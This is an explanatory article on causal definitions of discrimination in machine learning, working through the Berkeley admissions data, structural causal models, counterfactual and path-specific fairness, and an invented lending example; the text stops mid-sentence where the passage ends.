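# Causal definitions of discrimination in machine learning, and how they differ from feature attribution

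## Protected attributes, causal paths and group gaps: the background

Banks, employers and universities use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a place. In many countries, the law limits how far characteristics such as race or sex, known as protected attributes, may affect those decisions. Under a causal definition, a model discriminates when a protected attribute influences its decisions through chains of cause and effect that people judge unfair. Feature attribution instead divides a prediction among the model's inputs, and auditors often treat the protected attribute's share as a measure of discrimination. The simplest measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in their average prediction or rate of favourable decisions, which can be calculated without a causal theory or access to the model.

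The clearest example of what such a gap can establish is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973, where people rather than a model made the decisions.

### The Berkeley admissions data

*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) analysed 12,763 applications to Berkeley's 101 graduate departments. The university admitted 44.3% of men (3,738 of 8,442) and 34.6% of women (1,494 of 4,321), a gap of 9.7 percentage points. If men and women had had the same chance of admission, about 277 more women would have got in, and a shortfall that large almost never arises by luck.

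The three defined "bias" as a statistical association between sex and decision too strong to attribute to chance, and "discrimination" as a decision influenced by the applicant's sex when sex had no bearing on the applicant's qualifications. The 9.7-point gap showed bias, so they looked for its source. Because faculty in each department made most of the decisions, they checked the departments one at a time. Sixteen had no women applicants or turned nobody away. Among the other 85, four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a total shortfall of 26, and six had admitted significantly fewer men, with a total shortfall of 64. These departmental results did not account for the overall shortfall of 277 women.

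The gap arose because women generally applied in larger proportions to the departments that were hard to enter. They made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English and 2% of the applicants to mechanical engineering. Bickel and colleagues illustrated the effect with an invented university of two departments. "Machismatics" admits half of its 400 male and half of its 200 female applicants. "Social warfare" admits a third of its 150 male and a third of its 450 female applicants. Each department admits men and women at the same rate, yet the university as a whole admits 45% of men and 38% of women. When Bickel and colleagues recalculated the expected number of women admitted to the real Berkeley department by department, they found that the university had admitted about 60 more women than expected. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

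Many accounts give the Berkeley gap as 14 points. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, for instance, present 14% as what the analysis of Berkeley's applicants showed. That number belongs to the six largest departments only. R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley* describes this subset of 4,526 applicants, in which 1,198 of 2,691 men (44.5%) and 557 of 1,835 women (30.4%) got in. The subset comes bundled with the statistics software R, which probably explains how its gap came to stand for the whole university's. The counts reprinted in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) give these rates by department:

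| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 89 of 108 (82%) | 512 of 825 (62%) |
| B | 17 of 25 (68%) | 353 of 560 (63%) |
| C | 202 of 593 (34%) | 120 of 325 (37%) |
| D | 131 of 375 (35%) | 138 of 417 (33%) |
| E | 94 of 393 (24%) | 53 of 191 (28%) |
| F | 24 of 341 (7%) | 22 of 373 (6%) |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments and at a slightly lower rate in the other two. The two departments with the highest admission rates received just over half of the men's applications and 7% of the women's.

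The difference that remains once department is held fixed depends on how one weights the departments. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, weighted each department by its total number of applicants and got 39% for men and 43% for women. Weighting by where the women applied gives 30.2% for men and 30.4% for women. Weighting by where the men applied puts women ahead by 7 points, mostly because of the 108 women who applied to the first department in the table. None of these averages leaves men with an advantage, so department choice does account for the 14-point gap. However, if one department favoured men and another favoured women, the two could cancel in an average.

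### Why the gap does not settle who discriminated

It would be easy to conclude that the admissions committees were fair and leave it there. The comparison within departments rests on assumptions too.

One assumption, which Bickel and colleagues stated openly but had no practical way to test, is that men and women applying to the same field did not differ in ability or qualifications. If the few women who applied to a heavily male department were on average stronger than the men, equal admission rates would be a sign of discrimination.

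The statistician William Kruskal raised another difficulty in an exchange with Bickel, and *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) returns to it. Suppose that an unrecorded factor, such as the applicant's state of residence, affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Sex and residence then both influence the choice of department, which makes department a collider (a variable that two others both influence). The men and women who apply to the same department may therefore differ in residence, so comparing their admission rates mixes the effect of sex with the effect of residence. This could hide discrimination or create the appearance of it. Most later discussions of Berkeley assume that no such factor exists. Bhadane and colleagues developed statistical tests that do not need this assumption, and knew of no earlier work that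 had given a definite answer for Berkeley without it.

It also matters why women chose the departments they did. In a passage quoted in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), Bickel and his co-authors wrote that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. On that account, the outcome may be unfair even though the admissions committees did nothing wrong. The same admissions figures could also arise if some departments had a reputation for treating women badly, which kept women from applying.

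### Structural causal models

To keep such accounts apart, researchers write each one as a structural causal model, a formalism due largely to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model contains observed variables, such as sex, department and decision, and background factors, written U, which stand for everything else that makes one person differ from another. Nothing in the model causes the background factors. An equation for each observed variable fixes its value from some of the other observed variables and its own background factors. A probability distribution over the background factors completes the model, because the equations determine all the observed variables once those factors have values.

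Plečko and Bareinboim give a small model of admissions. Write A for the protected attribute (1 for a man, 0 for a woman), M for the department (1 for sciences, 0 for arts and humanities) and Ŷ for the decision, whether a committee or a machine makes it. Half the applicants are men. U_M and U_Y are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and

- M = 1 if U_M < 0.5 + 0.2A
- Ŷ = 1 if U_Y < 0.1 + 0.7M

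The attribute A does not appear in the equation for the decision, so the committee ignores sex. But men get in 59% of the time and women 45% of the time, a gap of 14 points, because more men apply to the sciences and the sciences admit more people. If the condition for admission is instead U_Y < 0.45 + 0.14A, the rates are the same, but the committee ignores department and favours men directly. Bareinboim and Plecko (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, a conference tutorial based on the paper, compare two rival mechanisms of this sort, only one of which involves direct discrimination by the university. The two could not be told apart from data on sex and admission alone, however much was collected. Records of department would distinguish these two particular models. Where the committee ignores sex, men get in 80% of the time in the sciences and 10% of the time in the humanities; where it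 favours men, their rate is 59% in both. But that inference again requires the assumption that no hidden factor affects both department and decision.

A causal graph is a drawing of such a model. It has a point for each observed variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first appears in the second's equation. Plečko and Bareinboim stress that the missing arrows are the assumptions. Leaving out the arrow from A to Ŷ asserts that there is no influence, whereas including it allows for an influence that may be zero.

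An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. The usual notation for setting everyone's attribute to 1 is do(A = 1). This differs from selecting the people who already have A = 1, since those people may also differ from others in ways that A did not cause. In the admissions model above, the two operations give the same rates because A is the only source of differences between men and women.

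A counterfactual is about what would have happened to a particular person, for example whether this woman would have been admitted had she been a man. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) sets out the standard three-step calculation. We can illustrate it using the first of the two admissions models and a woman who applied to the humanities and was rejected.

1. Infer her background factors from what happened (abduction). She chose the humanities, so her U_M is at least 0.5. She did not get in, so her U_Y is at least 0.1.
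2. Change the attribute (action). Set A = 1 and touch nothing else.
3. Recompute everything that follows (prediction). The threshold for choosing the sciences is now 0.7. Her U_M lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1, so it falls below 0.7 with probability 0.4. As a science applicant she would need a U_Y below 0.8, which, given that it is at least 0.1, has probability 7/9. As a humanities applicant she would fail again.

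The answer is 0.4 × 7/9, or about 31%. This is well below the 59% admission rate for applicants in general under do(A = 1), because it also uses what we know about her from her actual application.

The 31% also depends on assumptions that no data could confirm. Suppose each applicant had two independent random draws for department, one used if the applicant is a woman and the other if the applicant is a man. The graph and every admission rate, observed or under intervention, would stay the same, but the figure for this woman would rise to 54%. Anyone who defines fairness by counterfactuals about individuals has to make such assumptions.

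### Direct, mediated and non-causal paths

In a causal graph, the protected attribute A can be connected to the decision Ŷ in several ways. The direct path is a single arrow, A → Ŷ, and it exists when the decision rule responds to the attribute itself. A mediated path, A → M → Ŷ, runs through a mediator M, which is a variable the attribute affects. Department choice at Berkeley is the usual example. On a non-causal path, the attribute is associated with a confounder C, which it does not cause but which affects the decision. Changing a person's A would not change C, so any part of a group gap that comes through C is not an effect of the attribute.

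Plečko and Bareinboim propose a "standard fairness model" that assigns every variable one of these roles. They apply it to COMPAS, a tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending. Race is the protected attribute, age and gender are confounders, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge are mediators. The tool classified non-white people as high-risk at a rate 9 percentage points higher than for white people, and any of the paths could have contributed to this gap.

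The distinction between confounders and mediators matters because an analyst who compares the groups at a fixed value of a variable does the same calculation in both cases. Holding a confounder fixed removes an association that the attribute did not produce, whereas holding a mediator fixed removes part of the attribute's own influence. The analyst needs a causal model to tell which has happened, because the numbers in the table are not enough.

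A proxy is an input that carries information about the protected attribute, whether or not the attribute causes it, so both mediators and confounders can be proxies. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to buy them. They also suppose that people of a certain race like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour alone will overcharge people of that race even though it never looks at race, so deleting the protected attribute from a model's inputs does not guarantee fairness.

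Some authors use "proxy" more narrowly. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, consider an employer whose decisions vary with candidates' political beliefs. Beliefs affect both where candidates live and how much community service they do, and both affect hiring. The three authors think the employer can defend a disparity that comes through community service but not one that comes through home address. They reserve "proxy" for a mediator like the address and call community service an "explaining variable". This distinction is a moral and legal judgement about a path, which the causal graph does not represent.

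US law has two doctrines that bear on these judgements. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute, and the law forbids using the attribute in the decision. A claimant can try to show that a similarly situated person outside the protected group would have been treated better. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The law may permit such a practice as a business necessity if it is relevant to the job or the business. Plečko and Bareinboim connect disparate treatment with the direct path, and treat business necessity as a decision about which other paths to excuse.

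### A lending example

This invented example puts numbers on all of these paths. A bank's loan applicants fall into two groups of equal size, A = 0 and A = 1. The other variables are region of birth C, a stable job M and loan approval Ŷ, each 0 or 1.

- C = 1 for 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0. Group membership does not cause region of birth; the two merely go together.
- The probability of a stable job is 0.2 + 0.4A + 0.2C.
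- The probability of approval is 0.2 + 0.05A + 0.4M + 0.1C.

Region of birth is a confounder that affects approval both directly and through jobs. The stable job is a mediator. Region and job are both proxies for the group, and the bank's rule also depends on the group directly, through the term 0.05A. No hidden factor links any of the variables.

In group 1, the share with a stable job is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.72, and the approval rate is 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.598. In group 0, the share with a stable job is 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the approval rate is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.28 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.352. The demographic parity gap is therefore 24.6 percentage points. Part of this gap comes directly from the group term in the bank's rule, part through jobs and part through region of birth. Definitions of discrimination differ in which of these parts they count.

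## The view that any causal influence of the attribute is unfair

The strictest causal definition treats any part of a gap between groups that the protected attribute causes as unfair. A bank would then be responsible for the effect of group membership on its applicants' jobs, as well as for any direct use of group membership in its decision rule. Kusner and colleagues proposed the best-known version, counterfactual fairness, under which a prediction about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group.

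Kusner and colleagues base their argument on how people's records came about. Suppose a lender wants to predict default, and people without jobs default more often. Some employers are prejudiced and turn away qualified applicants from one group, so two people with the same qualifications have different chances of getting a job, and therefore of defaulting. A lender using a model that forecasts default perfectly will refuse someone a loan because an employer refused them a job. Kusner and colleagues think this is unfair, even if nobody at the lender is prejudiced, because it penalises people for something outside their control. They think the lender should rely on what the attribute did not cause, which here means the applicant's qualifications.

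Deleting the attribute from the inputs does not remove its influence through the employment record. Requiring only that the average decision be the same under do(A = 1) and do(A = 0) would permit a model that strongly favoured half the population because of their group and strongly penalised the other half, so the definition applies to each person separately.

### The definition and its lemma

Let X stand for all the recorded inputs other than A, including mediators and confounders. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with X = x and A = a,

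P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. The subscript A←a′ means that the attribute takes the value a′ and everything downstream of it changes accordingly. Both sides apply the steps of abduction, action and prediction to the same person's record, and they differ only in the value given to A.

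Under this view, a fair predictor may treat two people differently even when their records match. Suppose that a test score X follows the equation X = A + U, where A is the person's group. A person from group 1 who scores 5 has U = 4, while a person from group 0 who scores 5 has U = 5. A fair predictor built on U will rate them differently.

Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that A does not affect, directly or through other variables. Let W be such a variable. Its equation may contain background factors, which nothing causes, and other observed variables, but A cannot affect any of those, or it would affect W too. So, for any fixed values of U, changing A from a to a′ does not change W, and a predictor computed from such variables gives the same output. This holds for every value of U that fits the person's record, so the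 two distributions in the definition must be equal.

The lemma gives only a sufficient condition. A predictor may also use a variable that A affects, as long as the influence of A cancels out. For example, it could subtract from a test score the exact amount that group membership added.

The predictor may use background factors as inputs, which matters because race or sex may affect nearly everything on a person's record. Kusner and colleagues describe three levels of assumption. At Level 1, the predictor uses only recorded variables that the attribute does not affect. At Level 2, the analyst posits an unrecorded trait, such as knowledge, that influences the recorded variables with some randomness. At Level 3, the analyst assumes that each recorded variable is an exact function of the attribute plus a personal error term, which can then be calculated.

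1. For each person in the training data, work out which values of U fit the record, and draw several samples from that distribution.
2. Replace the person's row with several copies, each containing one sampled value of U.
3. Fit an ordinary predictor of Y to the enlarged data, giving it only U and the recorded variables that A does not affect.
4. For a new person, infer U from the record in the same way and report the average prediction.

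The final predictor never takes A as an input, but steps 1 and 4 use it as evidence about U. Anyone who applies the method therefore has to know each person's race or sex.

### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a survey by the Law School Admission Council covering 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They predicted first-year grades from college grades and scores on the LSAT, the entrance exam, with race and sex as protected attributes. They trained on 80% of the students and tested on the rest.

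They believed that race and sex affect both kinds of grade and the LSAT score, so they had no features to use at Level 1. Their Level 2 model assumes a trait called knowledge, independent of race and sex, that raises all three. Its predictor, Fair K, uses only the inferred knowledge. For Level 3, they predicted college grades and LSAT scores from race and sex alone. Fair Add uses the differences between the actual and predicted values. The table gives each predictor's typical error (root mean squared error) on the test students.

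| Predictor | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | College grades, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | College grades, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Remainders after removing race and sex | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The error was thus about 5% higher with Fair Add and 6% higher with Fair K than with the full model. These increases are small, but the full model did not have much accuracy to lose. Silva (2024), one of the four inventors of the criterion, points out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, a reply to critics, that the law school data are noisy and that even the full regression ranks students poorly.

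Kusner and colleagues also checked whether the two ordinary predictors were unfair. They took the Level 2 model as true, generated students with their real and with altered race or sex, and compared the predictions. The full model's predictions shifted when race changed, and the unaware model's shifted somewhat less. Changing sex made little difference to either, because the fitted model had only a weak link from sex to grades and test scores. They defend assuming the causal model is true as normal for testing a causal method, and it is, but because the results depend on that assumption, the experiment cannot show that knowledge is independent of race or that it works as they assumed.

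### When the recorded outcome is itself biased

Many fairness criteria treat the recorded outcome Y as the truth. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that wants to estimate crime by neighbourhood to allocate police. Its analyst merges a register of residents' race and neighbourhood with police arrest records. Because housing is segregated, race affects where people live. Neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests, although in this scenario people of different races break the law equally often. A resident with no recorded arrest (Y = 0) may well have committed a crime and not been caught.

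A model that predicts arrests accurately would direct police to the places that already have the most police. Checking its error rates among people with the same Y would not expose the problem, because the arrests themselves are biased.

Adding race to the inputs does not make the model counterfactually fair either. Write A for race, M for neighbourhood and Y for arrests, and suppose that M = αA + βU and Y = γU + θM. A regression of Y on M and A then reproduces Y exactly, which equals (γ + βθ)U + αθA. The prediction therefore still contains αθA, the contribution of segregation and uneven policing. A counterfactually fair predictor has to drop this term and use U alone. Yet Kusner and colleagues let U include policing practices as well as social and economic conditions, so the remedy works only if this mixture is unrelated to race.

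If the recorded outcomes are wrong, the usual measure of how much accuracy a model loses by being fair is wrong too. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, took a standard income dataset, invented a protected attribute and introduced errors into one group's outcomes. On the faulty outcomes, an ordinary model was 82.8% accurate and a counterfactually fair one 77.0%. On data without the errors, the fair model was more accurate, at 82.0% against 80.3%. Anthis and Veitch found no simple conditions that guarantee such a reversal when outcomes are wrong, so the result is an example of what can happen.

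### The lending example under this criterion

If every applicant to the invented bank belonged to group 1, 70% would have a stable job and 58% would get a loan. If every applicant belonged to group 0, the figures would be 30% and 37%. The total effect of group membership on loans is therefore 21 percentage points. Of these, 5 come from the group term in the bank's rule and 16 come from jobs (a 40-point difference in employment times the weight of 0.4). Counterfactual fairness rules out both effects. It allows the other 3.6 points of the 24.6-point gap because they come from region of birth, which group membership does not cause.

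By the lemma, a rule that uses only region is fair. Averaging the bank's present rule over the two groups with equal weight gives a rule with an approval probability of 0.385 + 0.18C. This rule would approve 49.3% of group 1 and 45.7% of group 0. It satisfies counterfactual fairness but still leaves the gap of 3.6 points.

The job record is harder to use. Suppose a background draw U_M, between 0 and 1, determines whether an applicant has a stable job. Among people with C = 0, those in group 0 have a job if U_M is below 0.2, and those in group 1 have one if it is below 0.6. A worker from group 0 would certainly have had a job as a member of group 1, while a worker from group 1 would have had one as a member of group 0 with probability one third. If the bank scores applicants by the average of their actual and counterfactual employment, the first worker gets 1 and the second gets 2/3. A job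 therefore counts for more in group 0, where jobs are harder to get.

However, the average that the bank reports does not satisfy the definition. Had the first worker belonged to group 1, she would still have had a job, and the bank would have given her a score of 2/3. A score computed from U_M itself would satisfy the definition, but the bank cannot observe U_M. The same problem can occur at step 4 of the training procedure.

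### The dispute over demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to having no demographic parity gap, and offer a proof in each direction. This equivalence would be awkward because counterfactual fairness requires a great deal of causal knowledge.

To prove the first direction, that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, they assume that the background factors are independent of the attribute. If a predictor is counterfactually fair, its predictions for people in group a would have the same distribution if those people all belonged to group a′. Because the background factors have the same distribution in both groups, these counterfactual members of a′ would receive the same distribution of predictions as its real members. The two groups therefore receive each prediction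 in the same proportions, which is demographic parity. Bhadane and colleagues prove the same result for the Berkeley case, assuming no hidden factors, and note that counterfactual fairness is then subject to Simpson's paradox, as demographic parity is.

For the converse, Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies parity. They define a new "latent variable" as that predictor's output, then define the fair prediction as the latent variable. Parity makes this variable independent of A, and in the constructed model, changing A does not change it. Every step is valid, but the causal model has been chosen to make the conclusion true. They acknowledge this and call the modification trivial. Others have treated the equivalence as settled. For example, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) relies on it to conclude that counterfactual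 fairness cannot detect proxy discrimination.

Silva accepts the first result for the simple case and rejects the second. His counterexample gives each person two potential test scores, one for each group, with a correlation of ρ between them. A school rates applicants by how many standard deviations they score above or below their own group's average. The ratings have the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds. But an applicant who scores one standard deviation above the average in group 0 would, on average, have scored only ρ standard deviations above it in group 1. Unless ρ is 1, changing the group changes the rating. Nobody could estimate ρ from data, because each person takes the test as a member of only one group.

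Parity also permits choices within a group that an individual criterion is meant to prevent. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a university that equalises admission rates by admitting only the women who faced the fewest barriers.

Anthis and Veitch show that which group criterion, if any, matches counterfactual fairness depends on how the attribute came to be associated with the outcome in the data.

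| Source of the association | Example | Matching group criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded outcome contains errors related to the group | Police bias affects which crimes lead to prosecution | Demographic parity |
| Group and outcome both affect who enters the data | Illness and social status both make a lab test more likely | Equalized odds: equal prediction rates among people with the same recorded outcome |
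| Group and other inputs both affect who enters the data | Group and financial history both affect who uses a particular bank | Calibration: equal outcome rates among people with the same prediction |

In Anthis and Veitch's experiments, the fair predictor came within half a percentage point of equality on the matching measure each time, and missed equality on the other two by at least 7 points. The results rest on strong assumptions. One is that the attribute has no effect on the outcome, which excludes the prejudiced employers who motivated the criterion. Another is "faithfulness", the assumption that no causal influences cancel exactly. Silva's school achieves parity through such a cancellation, since it subtracts each group's average. Anthis and Veitch suggest using existing tools for group criteria to enforce counterfactual fairness, but a tool that equalises the groups by this kind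 of adjustment violates faithfulness, which their suggestion depends on.

The newest paper, *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026), considers a Level 2 model in which the analyst can recover an underlying ability from the records. In this model, counterfactual fairness requires parity among people of the same ability, which is stricter than parity overall. The paper's definition holds ability fixed when the group changes and draws all other influences afresh. It avoids Silva's unknown correlation by assuming that nothing except ability carries over.

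Rosenblatt and Witter are right that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies parity if the attribute is independent of everything the predictor may use. The region-only lending rule shows that this condition can fail, because region is associated with group. Silva is right that parity does not imply counterfactual fairness without further causal assumptions. The implication from counterfactual fairness to parity is still useful for testing a causal model. When Rosenblatt and Witter reran the law school experiment, Level 2 predictions showed no sign of differing between groups, while Level 3 predictions differed far more than chance could explain. The Level 3 model implies parity, so its assumptions must be wrong for these data. As Silva says, this is a fault in the causal model, not the definition.

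Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, found the independence assumption in almost every model they surveyed. They explained that, for law schools, it means every man who applied would still have gone to college and taken the LSAT if he had been born female, and that the grades of these men would then have matched those of the women who applied. A randomised trial can justify an assumption like this, but it is doubtful for law school applicants because sex may affect who applies.

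They give the example of a severe disability that halves the time a student can work. An applicant who gets as far as law school despite it is probably exceptional, but a model with independent background factors would treat that person as an average applicant without the disability. Silva answers that a fair predictor can use both the actual and the counterfactual score. If the disability never raises anyone's score, a disabled applicant will rank at least as high as a non-disabled applicant with the same actual score. This meets part of the complaint, but under the independence assumption the disabled applicant still gets no credit for having reached the applicant pool.

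These disagreements are about which causal model is true, and the criterion cannot be applied without one. *Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) observes that two people with different models may disagree about how far the same criterion is met.

### The objection from justified mediators

Under counterfactual fairness, even the committee that ignores sex in the first admissions model is unfair, because sex still affects admission through the choice of department. Kusner and colleagues address this problem in an appendix on Berkeley. They judge the admissions gap acceptable if applicants chose their departments freely, and they sketch a version of the criterion that applies only to causal paths considered unfair.

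Forbidding any causal influence of the attribute can have drastic results. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, simulated 100,000 college applicants. Race affected educational opportunities, which affected both preparation and test scores, and the college saw only race and test score. Among the counterfactually fair policies, the one that did best on graduation and diversity was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance. Another policy with the same number of places would have produced more graduates and admitted more students from the disadvantaged group.

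Counterfactual fairness requires the highest chance of admission that any kind of applicant has to equal the average chance of the applicants that such a person might have been in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does. So if a change of race could lead to any score, everyone in the other group must also have the highest chance. The same argument in reverse shows that everyone in the first group must have it too, which makes admission a lottery with equal chances.

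By a similar argument, if the bank in the lending example sees only group, job and region, the only fair rules treat everyone from the same region alike, whether or not they have a job. The college can avoid a lottery if changing race would shift every applicant's score by the same fixed amount, because it can then set a separate threshold for each group. The Level 3 law school model makes this kind of assumption. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects would be rare in practice.

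Silva raises a related worry and calls it better motivated than the technical ones. A business owner whose customers are prejudiced is more likely to fail, and a loan granted on a fair score may leave that person in debt. He answers that lenders should not treat failure as inevitable, and that governments or charities could bear some of the risk. Even then, the lender needs to know the risk, and stable work is evidence about it.

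An admissions committee may also want to distinguish between mediators. Nilforoshan and colleagues imagine one that accepts the effect of race through academic preparation, because preparation matters for graduating, but objects to its effect through access to test coaching. Counterfactual fairness would require the committee to remove both effects.

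## The view that only some causal paths are unfair

Path-specific fairness is a criterion for decision-makers who, like that admissions committee, accept some effects of the protected attribute and object to others. It requires that the protected attribute have no effect on the decision along the paths judged unfair, but allows effects along the other paths.

The argument for this view is that a decision-maker may have a good reason, unrelated to the attribute, to use a mediator. A lender asks about employment because people with steady wages are more likely to repay, and it would ask even if every group had the same employment rate. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) applies this argument to Berkeley admissions and does not regard the effect of sex through the choice of department as unfair. To cancel that effect, the university would have had to favour women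 within departments or make every department equally hard to enter.

People may accept the direct path and object to an indirect one. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention a committee that openly considers race under an affirmative action policy, but wants to stop race from affecting its decisions through cultural bias in standardised tests.

### Natural direct and indirect effects

In 2001 Judea Pearl defined what it means for an effect to travel along one path and not another, and Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, build on his definitions. Write M(a) for the value a person's mediator would take if the attribute were a. Write Ŷ(a, M(a′)) for the decision if the rule saw the attribute as a while the mediator had the value M(a′). For a change of the attribute from 0 to 1, averaged over the population,

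- natural direct effect = E[Ŷ(1, M(0))] − E[Ŷ(0, M(0))]
- natural indirect effect = E[Ŷ(0, M(1))] − E[Ŷ(0, M(0))]

In the invented lending example, if everyone belonged to group 0, 30% of applicants would have a stable job and 37% would get a loan. If the bank treated these applicants as members of group 1, with their jobs unchanged, it would approve 42%. The direct effect is therefore 5 percentage points. If the bank treated everyone as group 0 but 70% had stable jobs, as if everyone belonged to group 1, it would approve 53%. The indirect effect is therefore 16 points, and the two effects add up to the total effect of 21 points.

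The direct and indirect effects add up to the total because the bank's rule is a plain sum. Suppose the bank also gave members of group 1 an extra 10 points for having a stable job. The total effect would rise to 28 points, with a direct effect of 8 and an indirect effect of 16. The remaining 4 points arise only when group and job change together. An analyst who changes the group first will count them as indirect (8 direct, 20 indirect), and one who changes the jobs first will count them as direct (12 direct, 16 indirect). Neither is wrong, but an auditor has to say which order they used.

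A controlled direct effect fixes the mediator at one value for everybody. In the same variant, it is 5 points if nobody has a stable job and 15 if everybody does. The natural direct effect is called "natural" because it gives each person the job status they would have had as a member of group 0. Since 30% would have had stable jobs, it is the weighted average of the two, 8 points.

### Effects along a chosen path

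Most decisions involve several mediators, which can affect each other. In Nilforoshan and colleagues' college example, educational opportunities affect the test score both through coaching and through academic preparation. The committee objects only to the coaching path, which runs from race to opportunities to the score to the decision. Computing the effect along that path takes five steps.

1. Take an applicant with their actual race and work out their opportunities, preparation and score.
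2. Change race, and work out the opportunities they would then have had.
3. Leave preparation as it was in step 1, since the path does not run through it.
4. Recompute the score from the new opportunities and the old preparation.
5. Recompute the decision from the new score and the applicant's actual race.

Suppose better opportunities add 15 points to the score through coaching and 20 through preparation. This procedure changes the score by 15 points, whereas counterfactual fairness would change it by 35.

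Path-specific fairness holds if the average decision among all applicants who share certain recorded characteristics W stays the same after such a change. If W contains everything on the application and all causal paths count as unfair, the criterion is the same as counterfactual fairness. If W contains less, the criterion constrains averages over broader groups, and individual effects within each group may cancel.

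### How the main proposals remove an unfair effect

Researchers agree more on the idea than on how to apply it. A hypothetical example illustrates the differences. An employer scores applicants using a manager's reference and a skills test. It considers it acceptable for group membership to affect the score through skills, but not directly or through the reference. Good references also get people onto training courses, which improve their skills.

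- Belonging to group 1 adds 2 points to the reference, 1 point to skills and 1 point directly to the score.
- Each point of reference adds 1 point to the score and 0.5 to skills.
- Each point of skills adds 3 points to the score.

The paths that begin with the direct arrow or the reference have a combined effect of 1 + 2 × (1 + 0.5 × 3) = 6 points. The accepted effect through skills is 3 points.

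Kilbertus and colleagues (2017) offered two definitions of discrimination. The first, unresolved discrimination, exists if a causal path runs from the attribute to the prediction without passing through a "resolving variable", a mediator whose dependence on the attribute the analyst accepts. Skills would be resolving here, so the path from group to reference to skills to score would be allowed, even though the reference is biased. The second, proxy discrimination, exists if changing the proxy itself, here the reference, would change the prediction. Altering a reference is easier to imagine than altering someone's race, which makes this definition attractive. To remove proxy discrimination, the employer would give the reference a weight of −1.5, to offset exactly the 1.5 points that each point of reference adds through skills. Chiappa and Gillam object that this discards everything in the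 reference, including information about the applicant that is unrelated to group.

Nabi and Shpitser (2018) keep the unfair effect within a narrow range around zero while fitting the model. Because an applicant's reference and skills are still affected by the unfair influence, their method replaces both with averages for people in the same group with the same confounder values. Two applicants from the same group with very different skills could then get the same score, and Chiappa and Gillam expect this to make predictions less accurate.

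Their own method keeps the mediators but corrects them. For an applicant from group 1, it takes 2 points off the reference and the resulting 1 point off skills, and ignores the direct bonus. The score falls by 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 points, while the 3 accepted points and all the applicant's individual strengths remain. For nonlinear models, the method infers hidden variables with neural networks and reruns the model with the attribute changed along the unfair arrows. These are the abduction, action and prediction steps of ordinary counterfactuals, limited to certain arrows, so the method also relies on assumptions about individuals that no data could confirm.

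Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, showed that many of these criteria differ only in which people they apply to and which causal paths they rule out.

| Criterion | Whose decisions | Paths that must carry no effect |
|---|---|---|
| No total effect | The whole population | All causal paths |
| No direct discrimination | The whole population | The direct arrow |
| No indirect discrimination | The whole population | Paths through inputs that the law does not justify |
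| Counterfactual fairness | People with the same attribute and inputs | All causal paths |
| No individual indirect discrimination | People with the same attribute and inputs | Paths through inputs that the law does not justify |

Wu and colleagues believed nobody had studied the combination in the last row. They also showed how to calculate upper and lower limits for an effect when the data cannot determine its exact value.

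*PopResume* (2026) applies this approach to auditing AI tools that screen résumés. It divides the mediators into job-relevant qualifications and demographic proxies and measures a separate effect through each. Qualifications and proxies can influence each other, so the measured effects depend on which the auditor changes first, as in the example of the bank's extra points for jobs. *PopResume* averages the results from the two orders.

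### Splitting a gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts

The effects so far leave out confounding, but an auditor usually starts from a gap between groups, which includes it. Zhang and Bareinboim give the example of a company that hires only on education. In their example, educated people are less religious, so the company hires believers less often, and a rejected applicant sues. Every standard measure of a causal effect is zero because religion affects neither education nor hiring, so the court has no explanation for the large hiring gap.

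Their solution is to begin with the people in one group and change one thing at a time until they match the other group. For the lending example, starting from group 0:

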